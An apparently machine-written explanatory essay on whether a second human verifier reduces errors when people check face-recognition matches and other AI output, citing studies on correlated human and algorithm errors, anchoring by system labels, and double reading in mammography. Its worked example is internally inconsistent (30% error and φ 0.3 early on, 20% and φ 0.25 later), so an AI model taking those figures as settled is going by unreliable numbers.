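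White, Dunn and colleagues tested this task in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015) by giving people lists of candidates that an algorithm had picked from a database of passport photographs. Participants made errors on more than half of the lists for adult faces. Passport officers who used the system daily did no better than students, but specially trained facial examiners scored about 20 percentage points higher. Experience with the software is therefore not enough to establish the competence that Article 14(5) requires.

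People and algorithms also tend to find the same faces similar. In *Twin Identification over Viewpoint Change*, a 2023 paper by Parde and colleagues, 87 people and a neural network judged whether pairs of photographs, some of identical twins, showed the same person. Both did worse on the twins than on other pairs of different people, and their similarity ratings were significantly correlated for six of nine types of image pair. These results make independent errors unlikely, but they don't give a φ for false matches in real systems.

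Knowing the system's answer may add to the problem. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) had 376 volunteers rate how similar two faces were, some after seeing a label that called the faces the same or different. Ratings shifted toward the label, whether the volunteers thought a person or a computer had supplied it. The labels didn't affect how well volunteers told matching pairs from non-matching ones, but they did change how much similarity volunteers required before calling two faces a match. Under Article 14(5), both verifiers normally know that the system has reported a match, which could make both more willing to confirm it.

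A second person is still useful. In a 2018 comparison of examiners and algorithms, Phillips and colleagues found that averaging the judgements of several forensic examiners was substantially more accurate than relying on one. Combining one examiner with the best algorithm was more accurate than combining two examiners. But these results are for face matching in general, and the two-person rule matters most when the algorithm has already made an error.

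Suppose each verifier would wrongly confirm 30% of the system's false matches, and their errors have a correlation (φ) of 0.3. Both would confirm 15% of the false matches, compared with 9% if their errors were independent. Adding the second verifier would halve the number of false matches that lead to action.

An organisation could improve on that by hiding the first verifier's decision from the second and mixing in pairs that the system did not consider matches, so that confirming is not the obvious answer. When two faces look very similar, it should also look for other evidence, such as whether the person was in another city at the time, which neither verifier can learn from the photographs.

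### Should organisations keep a second reviewer anyway?

Correlated errors reduce the value of a second reviewer but rarely eliminate it. In the worked example, a similar reviewer still caught six of the ten remaining errors. The European Commission's screening guidelines estimate that, per 100,000 mammograms, double reading finds 37 more cancers than single reading and leads to 48 fewer interval cancers. Most of the evidence predates digital mammography, and the guidelines recommend double reading only conditionally. They also note that the benefit was greater where readers were less experienced, which suggests that a second check may be worthwhile when reviewers are new to checking AI output.

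Having two reviewers also means that neither can approve a dangerous output alone, whether by mistake or on purpose, and neither bears all the blame for an error that anyone might have missed. Reviewers may also be more careful if they know a colleague could find their mistakes. But in experiments on shared checking, people sometimes worked less hard when they had a partner, so deterring carelessness probably requires a record of who missed what.

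A second review can add many false positives and be expensive. The same guidelines estimate that a second reading adds 443 false positives per 100,000 mammograms, or about 12 for each additional cancer found. Reading a mammogram takes less than a minute, so a second reading is a small part of a screening programme's budget. But a careful review of a long report or a large program can take days, and a second one may cost more than producing the output. The money might then be better spent on automated tests or access to better evidence.

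A second reviewer can also make people trust a review process more than they should. The guidelines cite interviews with 48 French women, 27 of whom had chosen the organised screening programme and considered it trustworthy because a second radiologist checks negative mammograms. Managers may feel the same about AI output that two people have approved, and release it more widely or give each reviewer less time. If each reviewer in the example missed 38% of errors instead of 20%, with φ still at 0.25, the pair would miss about as many errors as one careful reviewer working alone.
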